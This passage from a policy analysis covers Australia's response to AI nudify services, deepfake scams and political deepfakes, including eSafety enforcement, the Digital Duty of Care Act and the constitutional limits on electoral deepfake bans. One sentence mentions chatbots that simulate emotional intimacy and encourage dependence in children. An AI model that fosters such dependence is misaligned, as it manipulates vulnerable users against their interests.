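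eSafety's next major target was a provider based in Argentina. According to eSafety (2026), the provider had ignored an approach shortly after the new codes began, and by March 2026 its service was getting nearly 40,000 Australian visits a month. In May eSafety gave it 14 days to keep children out. This was eSafety's first enforcement action under the Age-Restricted Material Codes for systemic non-compliance.

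This time the provider responded by withdrawing the service and two associated ones, according to eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia*. Australians could still see a blurred landing page but couldn't log in, and the company said the services would stay offline until it had introduced age checks. After a second direction in early June, another provider promised to comply within three weeks. eSafety said the seven most used nudify services in Australia had either left or taken steps to comply.

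### Whether users can get round it

The most obvious objection to acting against individual services is that others will replace them, and the events of 2026 partly support it. eSafety reported in May that Australian traffic to the Argentine service had risen sharply over the previous six months. The British services had withdrawn almost exactly six months before that announcement. Some of their users had probably moved to the Argentine service, although eSafety didn't draw this connection and use of these services may have been growing anyway. Even if all of the 40,000 visits came from those users, they were well under half of what the British services had lost, but smaller sites may have gained some of the rest.

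The three British services came back under a new owner, with age assurance and other safety measures. eSafety presents this as compliance, and for schools it may be an improvement. It does much less to protect a woman from a colleague or former partner who is old enough to pass an age check.

A user can also get around a country block with a virtual private network (VPN), a cheap and common service that makes a computer appear to be elsewhere. Inman Grant says regulators should keep "adding friction" in response to evasion, including by making it harder for these companies to earn money. She has said that age assurance is "by no means a silver bullet". Friction probably works better on a 15-year-old acting on impulse than on someone like Rotondo, who described making deepfakes as a hobby. eSafety's figures measure visits to websites, so they can't show how many fewer images students have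 made.

Overseas companies have been more responsive than one might expect. Inman Grant holds that anyone who profits from Australian users must follow Australian law, wherever the company is based. The Argentine provider ignored an informal approach but gave in to a formal direction. It may have worried more about disappearing from search results than about a fine Australia would have had trouble collecting. The suppliers in these cases all gave in before eSafety asked a court for a penalty, so the $49.5 million maximum has not yet been tested against a company that refuses to comply.

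Search engines and app stores are easier to reach, because the big ones do business in Australia. By June 2026 eSafety was examining whether they were meeting their own obligations over nudify apps. Acting through them doesn't depend on the cooperation of a company whose whole business is the abuse.

General-purpose and open models are a harder problem. Hugging Face's new terms of service can't stop someone from running a model they have already downloaded. The terms also concern child exploitation and terrorism, so they don't obviously apply to a model for digitally undressing adults. Targeting the host can still reduce the number of people who find such a model.

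Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, began allowing users to nudify photos in late 2025, which showed that the problem extends beyond obscure websites. Anika Wells, the communications minister, later cited her intervention over Grok when defending new ministerial powers to make online safety rules, according to The Nightly's *Social media laws*. A person shown in a Grok image can complain to eSafety once someone posts it, as with any other deepfake. But it wouldn't be sensible to block all of Grok as a nudify service. Most people use it for other things, so a rule for such products has to address what they will generate.

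### The promised ban and the rival bills

The government had promised a ban in September 2025. Rintoul, in *Deepfake abuse app ban*, reported that Wells wanted to outlaw apps for making deepfake nudes, along with undetectable stalking tools. In the Australian Government's *Doorstop Canberra*, Wells told journalists that the government "will not tolerate this". The later proposal, described in the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety*, was somewhat narrower and would give eSafety new powers to order the removal of nudify apps and websites.

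A draft of the law, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), appeared in September. It would apply to apps and websites designed or used predominantly to generate fake nudes. eSafety could order an app store to remove such an app, or a search engine to remove links and advertising, normally within 24 hours. Either would face a civil penalty for refusing. The draft's provisions on fake nudes did not make it an offence to run or use a nudify service.

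These provisions would close the gap for adults in the existing codes, because they don't depend on the age of the user or of the person shown. The second half of the test is also useful, because a company couldn't avoid it by calling its product a photo editor if most customers use it to undress people. The test would still not cover Grok and similar products.

The draft also covered cases like Rotondo's. Once eSafety had issued a removal notice for an intimate image, it could order a search engine to stop linking to the image, even if the person who posted it did nothing. The bill still included these link deletion notices when the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee examined it in November, according to the committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026).

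Parliament passed the bill on 25 November 2026 after the government reached a deal with the Greens (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). The powers against nudify services are already in force. According to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*, they include blocking notices as well as removal notices, which goes further than the September draft's provisions on fake nudes. So the government has created a way to make nudify services hard to reach from Australia, which is less than most people would understand by a ban.

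The rest of the Act is the government's main response to general-purpose tools. It creates a duty of care that requires online services to deal with the risks of serious harm from their own features. The duty covers AI chatbot providers, according to Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*. The maximum penalty is 5% of global revenue, according to So, who also quotes Tina Popa, a law lecturer at RMIT University. Popa expects the Act to give people a clearer way to seek compensation from social media companies. Under the September draft, the duty would start a year after the Act became law, and the existing codes and standards would lapse then. If the final Act kept that timetable, eSafety will lose the rules behind all of its successes against nudify services and have to rely on a broader duty that no court has yet interpreted.

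Kate Chaney, an independent MP with her own bill on AI tools, won government support for an amendment to the duty of care bill. The amendment has little to do with deepfakes. It requires services to protect children from chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage dependence, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*.

Independent senator David Pocock's My Face, My Rights bill is closer to the subject. It reached the Senate on 24 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Online safety and other legislation amendment (My face, My rights) Bill 2025*. It is unclear whether either private bill has advanced since. Pocock's bill addresses realistic synthetic material in general and would protect a person's identity, whereas the 2024 Act and the new powers over nudify services both depend on sexual content or nudity.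 Such a right could help someone whose face or voice is used in a fake advertisement, but it would also bring many more kinds of speech within the law, including political satire.

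## Deepfakes of politicians: campaigns, scams and pages run for profit

The 2024 Act covers only sexual material, so it doesn't protect a politician whose face appears in a fake news story or a scam advertisement. In her 2018 article, Bogle warned about a fake released just before an election. The political material she investigated in 2026 circulated when no federal election was near, and the people who posted it seemed more interested in making money than in winning votes.

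### Pages run for money

One Nation is a right-wing populist party led by Senator Pauline Hanson. In June 2026 the Guardian published Bogle's *Pro-One Nation Facebook groups appear to be run by foreign 'meme factories'*, an analysis of 14 large public groups that support the party. According to a media directory's summary of the article, overseas creators, particularly in Indonesia and India, appeared to run most of the groups or supply much of their content. They posted outrage bait, anti-Muslim content, material copied from the party and AI-generated images. Experts described the groups as possible "engagement farms", which attract an Australian audience so the creators can earn money from advertising, subscriptions or the platform itself.

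Bogle also linked one group to an account that impersonated the federal MP David Farley and promoted cryptocurrency investments. Meta, which owns Facebook, removed the account after the Guardian contacted the company, and said it would review breaches of its policies. One Nation said people had been impersonating its members for years, but declined to answer detailed questions.

In August Bogle and Aqwam F. Hanifan profiled one of the creators, a woman in West Java called Adira. She posts AI-generated images and questions about Islam in groups devoted to Hanson and to the American conservative Charlie Kirk (article summarised in Drecksler 2026, *Meta's creator program pays Indonesian accounts*). Facebook recommends some of the groups to her, and she hears about others in group chats with fellow Indonesian creators, who tell each other where the money is good. "We are just seeking dollars",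 she told the reporters, adding that "the Pauline group has great dollars" (quoted in DW Innovation 2026).

The money comes from a Meta program that pays creators based on how much engagement their posts get. Meta says it paid creators nearly $3 billion in total for 2025. Researchers in the article argued that paying for engagement encourages political outrage. Drecksler reports that Meta didn't answer the Guardian's questions but said it had suspended seven of the 14 groups from the June investigation.

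Adira can't speak for every creator's motives, but her account fits what other journalists found. In March 2026 ABC NEWS Verify, the ABC's fact-checking team, looked at about 370 images that 14 foreign-run accounts had posted in a week. More than half showed Hanson, according to RMIT's *The Repost #10* (2026). (This was a separate investigation, and the 14 accounts are not Bogle's 14 groups.) If creators are motivated by money, Hanson's prominence may mostly reflect what Australians react to. Creators could feature her this often without working for her party, and none of the reporting shows that One Nation paid for the groups.

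Other pages earn their money outside Facebook. AAP FactCheck's *The fake political news pages fooling countless Aussies* describes pages with names such as The Australian and Australia Times. Users in Vietnam ran them to send readers to an external website. The pages published AI-generated stories several times a day, many about parliament and some about invented confrontations in television interviews. The Star's *'Industrial' clickbait disinformation targets Australian politics* (2026) reports on similar pages, also managed from Vietnam, whose stories included made-up comments from right-wing politicians.

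Much of what these pages publish is not deepfake material. A question about Islam, a copied party poster or an invented quotation in a text article doesn't make a real person appear to do something on screen. A law against deepfakes would therefore cover only some of the posts, even if Australian police could act against a creator in West Java or Vietnam. Meta can act against all of the posts because it decides which creators to pay.

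### Scams

The Guardian reported in 2024 on scam videos on Facebook that used the faces of politicians, including Nationals senator Bridget McKenzie and former prime minister Scott Morrison. Women's Agenda's *AI deepfakes are warping Australian politics* covers these cases and fake investment videos of ministers Katy Gallagher and Penny Wong.

Two years later the scams had become more elaborate. In June 2026 scammers circulated AI images of opposition leader Angus Taylor storming off the set of the ABC program *Insiders* after a clash with Senator Jacqui Lambie that never happened. *Fake political spat used to peddle AI investment scam* (Lee, 2026) reported that the story was meant to sell an investment and first appeared on a website that copied the look of ABC News. The Vietnamese pages also often invent television arguments, and Women's Agenda found a similar fake of Hanson and Prime Minister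 Anthony Albanese that many commenters took to be real. Viewers can't easily tell whether such an image is meant to attract clicks or to defraud them.

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates financial services, described the usual sequence of these scams in a 2026 warning. An ad on a well-known platform leads to a fake news article with a celebrity endorsement and fabricated comments from the public. Once the victim leaves contact details, the scammers follow up with scripted phone calls and a fake trading platform, and may pay out small profits to build trust. They also plant good reviews and supportive articles for people who search for the company's name to find.

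People reported losing $7.4 million in the financial year to June 2026 to scams using the 11 most impersonated Australians. That figure doesn't measure the cost of political deepfakes, because only four of the 11 are politicians (Albanese, Lambie, Taylor and Hanson). Most of the others are financial commentators or business figures. The true total could also be much higher, because the figure counts only losses reported to Scamwatch, a government service, and many victims presumably never report theirs.

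ASIC removed more than 19,400 online scams in the same year, up from 6,915 the year before. The regulator says it has stepped up its removals, which partly explains the increase. The total also includes phishing links and fake trading sites that may not involve deepfakes.

Scams are the easiest part of the subject to judge, because nobody defends them as political speech and fraud was illegal long before deepfakes. But the people responsible are hard to find.

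### What the parties did openly

In July 2024 the Queensland branch of the Liberal National Party (LNP), then in opposition, posted a TikTok video of the Labor premier, Steven Miles, dancing to a pop song. In the caption, the party complained about rent and power bills while "the premier made a sandwich on TikTok". The party labelled the video as AI-generated, but Miles called it "a very dangerous turning point", because people had learned to distrust photos but not video. SBS's *Fake video of the Queensland premier dancing* reports that Miles promised Labor would make no such videos for the state election that October.

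Miles's own party had already released a similar parody. Federal Labor published one of Peter Dutton, then the federal opposition leader, on 4 June, as Michael Davis, a research fellow at the University of Technology Sydney, pointed out in UTS's *Dirty dancing* (2024). Davis thought both videos were fairly innocuous but worried that they would make deepfakes a normal part of campaigning. He also noticed that the labels were in the posts, not in the videos themselves. Anyone who downloaded either video could repost it without the label.

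By 2026 AI-made campaign material had become much harsher. Dib (2026), in *Inside One Nation's Extreme, AI-Fuelled Campaign Launch*, reports that the party's launch featured an AI-generated video montage about various racial minorities. Hamilton (2026), in *Brief*, a hostile commentary on the party's marketing, says the launch was for the Victorian election and that another One Nation ad was an AI-made, almost word-for-word copy of one for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu.

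If the people in the montage are invented, it isn't a deepfake, because no real person appears to do anything in it. A ban on deepfakes would then cover the parody of Miles dancing but not the montage, which many people would find more troubling.

### How much damage political deepfakes have done

In September 2025, four months after the federal election, the Australian Electoral Commission (AEC), which ran it, said there had been no evidence so far that AI in election communication had been "the determining factor in election results". Roth and Gotsis (2026) quote this statement in *Political deepfakes and the new laws in NSW*, a research paper for the NSW parliament, and report similar findings from overseas. For example, Labuz and Nehring examined deepfakes in 11 countries with elections or campaigns in 2023 and concluded that none had been decisive.

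Voters had expected worse. The software company Adobe surveyed 1,010 Australians in March 2025, shortly before the election. It found that 77% believed political deepfakes had increased in the previous three months, and 69% were concerned about their effect on the election. But the survey measured beliefs about deepfakes, and 86% of respondents said AI had made it harder to tell what was real, which suggests they weren't in a good position to know how many they had seen. Adobe also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it promotes a system for labelling the origin of images.

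Counts of political deepfakes are poor. By April 2026 the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, an academic and private project, held 2,201 cases from around the world, but Roth and Gotsis found only one from Australia. It was a picture of the Victorian MP Georgie Purcell, broadcast by a television channel, that had been altered to enlarge her breasts and make her clothing more revealing. The channel blamed AI, but Adobe, whose Photoshop software was involved, rejected that explanation. The database omitted the Dutton video and several other well-known Australian examples, so it can't show that the 2025 campaign was free of deepfakes.

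Collecting material directly from voters only partly avoids this problem. Researchers gathered over 22,000 ads from voters' phones for a study of the 2025 campaign, but ads don't show what people saw in ordinary posts, which groups like the ones Bogle investigated use to reach their members.

The AEC's statement also has limits, because voters take in so much information during a campaign that they often can't say what changed their minds, and a deepfake could influence them without leaving evidence. Even a small effect could matter in a marginal seat, which might be decided by 100 votes. Still, if deepfakes were regularly swaying large numbers of voters, researchers in so many countries would probably have noticed.

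Experiments do find harm to individual politicians. Roth and Gotsis describe a 2025 study by V. Dan in which deepfake videos suggesting a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice substantially damaged the reputations of innocent politicians. Journalists' fact checks greatly reduced the damage and sometimes removed it. In a 2024 study by Hameleers and colleagues, implausible fakes, which were far from the politician's known views, did more harm than plausible ones. Neither experiment measured real votes.

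During Ireland's presidential election campaign in October 2025, fake news reports showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing, and claimed that the election was cancelled and another candidate had won by default. Connolly complained to the platforms and the electoral commission, and some of the platforms removed the videos. She also publicly confirmed that she was still running, and went on to win. A little-known candidate for a local seat, with no press office and only a day until the vote, might not have been able to correct the story in time.

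Davis was more concerned about the "liar's dividend", the advantage dishonest politicians gain when they can dismiss genuine recordings as fake. The incidents database also tracks these false accusations and had recorded 13 by April 2026, compared with 2,201 deepfakes. But that count is a poor measure of the slower loss of trust that Davis had in mind. Labuz and Nehring saw signs of such a loss, though they found no election that a deepfake had decided.

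### What the law should restrict

Federal law restricts little of this. UTS explains that section 329 of the Commonwealth Electoral Act prohibits deceptive material only where it concerns how to vote. A fake video of an official telling people to number their ballot papers wrongly would probably break that law, but a fake video of a party leader promising to abolish Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, would not, even if many people believed it. The AEC told a parliamentary inquiry in 2024 that it lacked the legal tools to deal with the risk AI posed to elections.

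South Australia and New South Wales have responded with laws aimed specifically at deepfakes. The NSW reforms of March 2026 include a ban on publishing deepfakes during an election period. One argument for such a ban is that a correction may not reach voters before they vote. Another is that an official only has to establish whether the politician really said the words, which is usually much easier than deciding, under a general law about truth, whether a claim about tax or hospital funding is misleading.

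A Senate committee on AI pointed out that deepfakes can damage a candidate's reputation early in a campaign, confuse people about voting near its end, or support false claims of fraud after it. A ban limited to the election period would miss the last kind if the period ends on polling day. It would also miss most of what Bogle found, since those groups operate all year.

Others would prefer a law that penalises misleading statements of fact in election advertising, whether or not the advertiser used AI. South Australia and the Australian Capital Territory (ACT) already have truth in political advertising laws. Bill Browne of the Australia Institute, a think tank, called for new advertising laws in Queensland after the Miles video. In a poll by the institute during the 2023 referendum campaign, 87% of respondents supported truth in political advertising laws.

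This approach makes more sense in principle, because a lie does the same damage whatever software produced it, but it doesn't suit every deepfake. A court could test the claims about rent and power bills in the LNP's caption, but the deepfake of the premier dancing isn't a statement of fact. The South Australian and ACT laws also applied only to paid advertising when Davis wrote in July 2024, so they wouldn't have covered an ordinary post in a Facebook group. Someone also has to rule on disputed claims during a campaign, which could damage an electoral commission's reputation for neutrality.

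Opponents of new limits can point to an analysis, cited by Roth and Gotsis, of a sample of 70 political deepfakes from the 2024 US presidential election, in which 78.3% made no attempt to deceive. They relied on humour, cultural references or flattery, and more of them praised a politician than attacked one. A broad ban would mostly catch such material. The LNP defended the Miles video as a clearly labelled way to reach young voters. The social media researcher Susan Grantham didn't approve of using AI images in campaigns but considered the disclaimers a positive step. She also doubted that rules for parties would be enough, because people outside the parties can make deepfakes too.

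The remaining 21.7% of the sample, about 15 deepfakes, could have deceived people. They justify some restriction, but not restricting the other 55.

The Constitution may force legislators to make this distinction anyway. Australia has no general constitutional right to free speech, but the Constitution requires that voters choose their parliament. In 1992 the High Court reasoned that voters can't choose properly unless they can discuss politics, and from this it derived the implied freedom of political communication. The freedom limits what parliaments can do but gives individuals no personal right. A court first asks whether a law burdens political communication and whether its purpose is compatible with representative government. If both are true, the law must be suitable for its purpose and necessary, meaning that no obvious and practical alternative would burden speech less. The burden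 must also not be out of proportion to the good the law does.

Early court cases support both sides of the argument over deepfake laws. In 1992 the High Court struck down a federal ban on most political advertising on television and radio during elections. Three years later South Australia's Supreme Court upheld the state's truth in political advertising law. Protecting voters from deception is therefore a plausible purpose for an electoral deepfake ban, and the argument is likely to be about whether a ban is necessary. A challenger would say that a compulsory label would achieve the same purpose while restricting speech less, and 78% of the people in Adobe's survey wanted clear labelling rules. The government could reply that labels come off when people repost a video, as Davis's observation about the dancing videos implies. That reply works for a realistic fake of a candidate withdrawing,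 but it's much weaker for an obvious parody, which nobody would believe even without a label.

Members of the NSW parliament disagreed about whether the new offences are consistent with the implied freedom. The state's next election, in 2027, will be the first chance to see how the offences work in a campaign.
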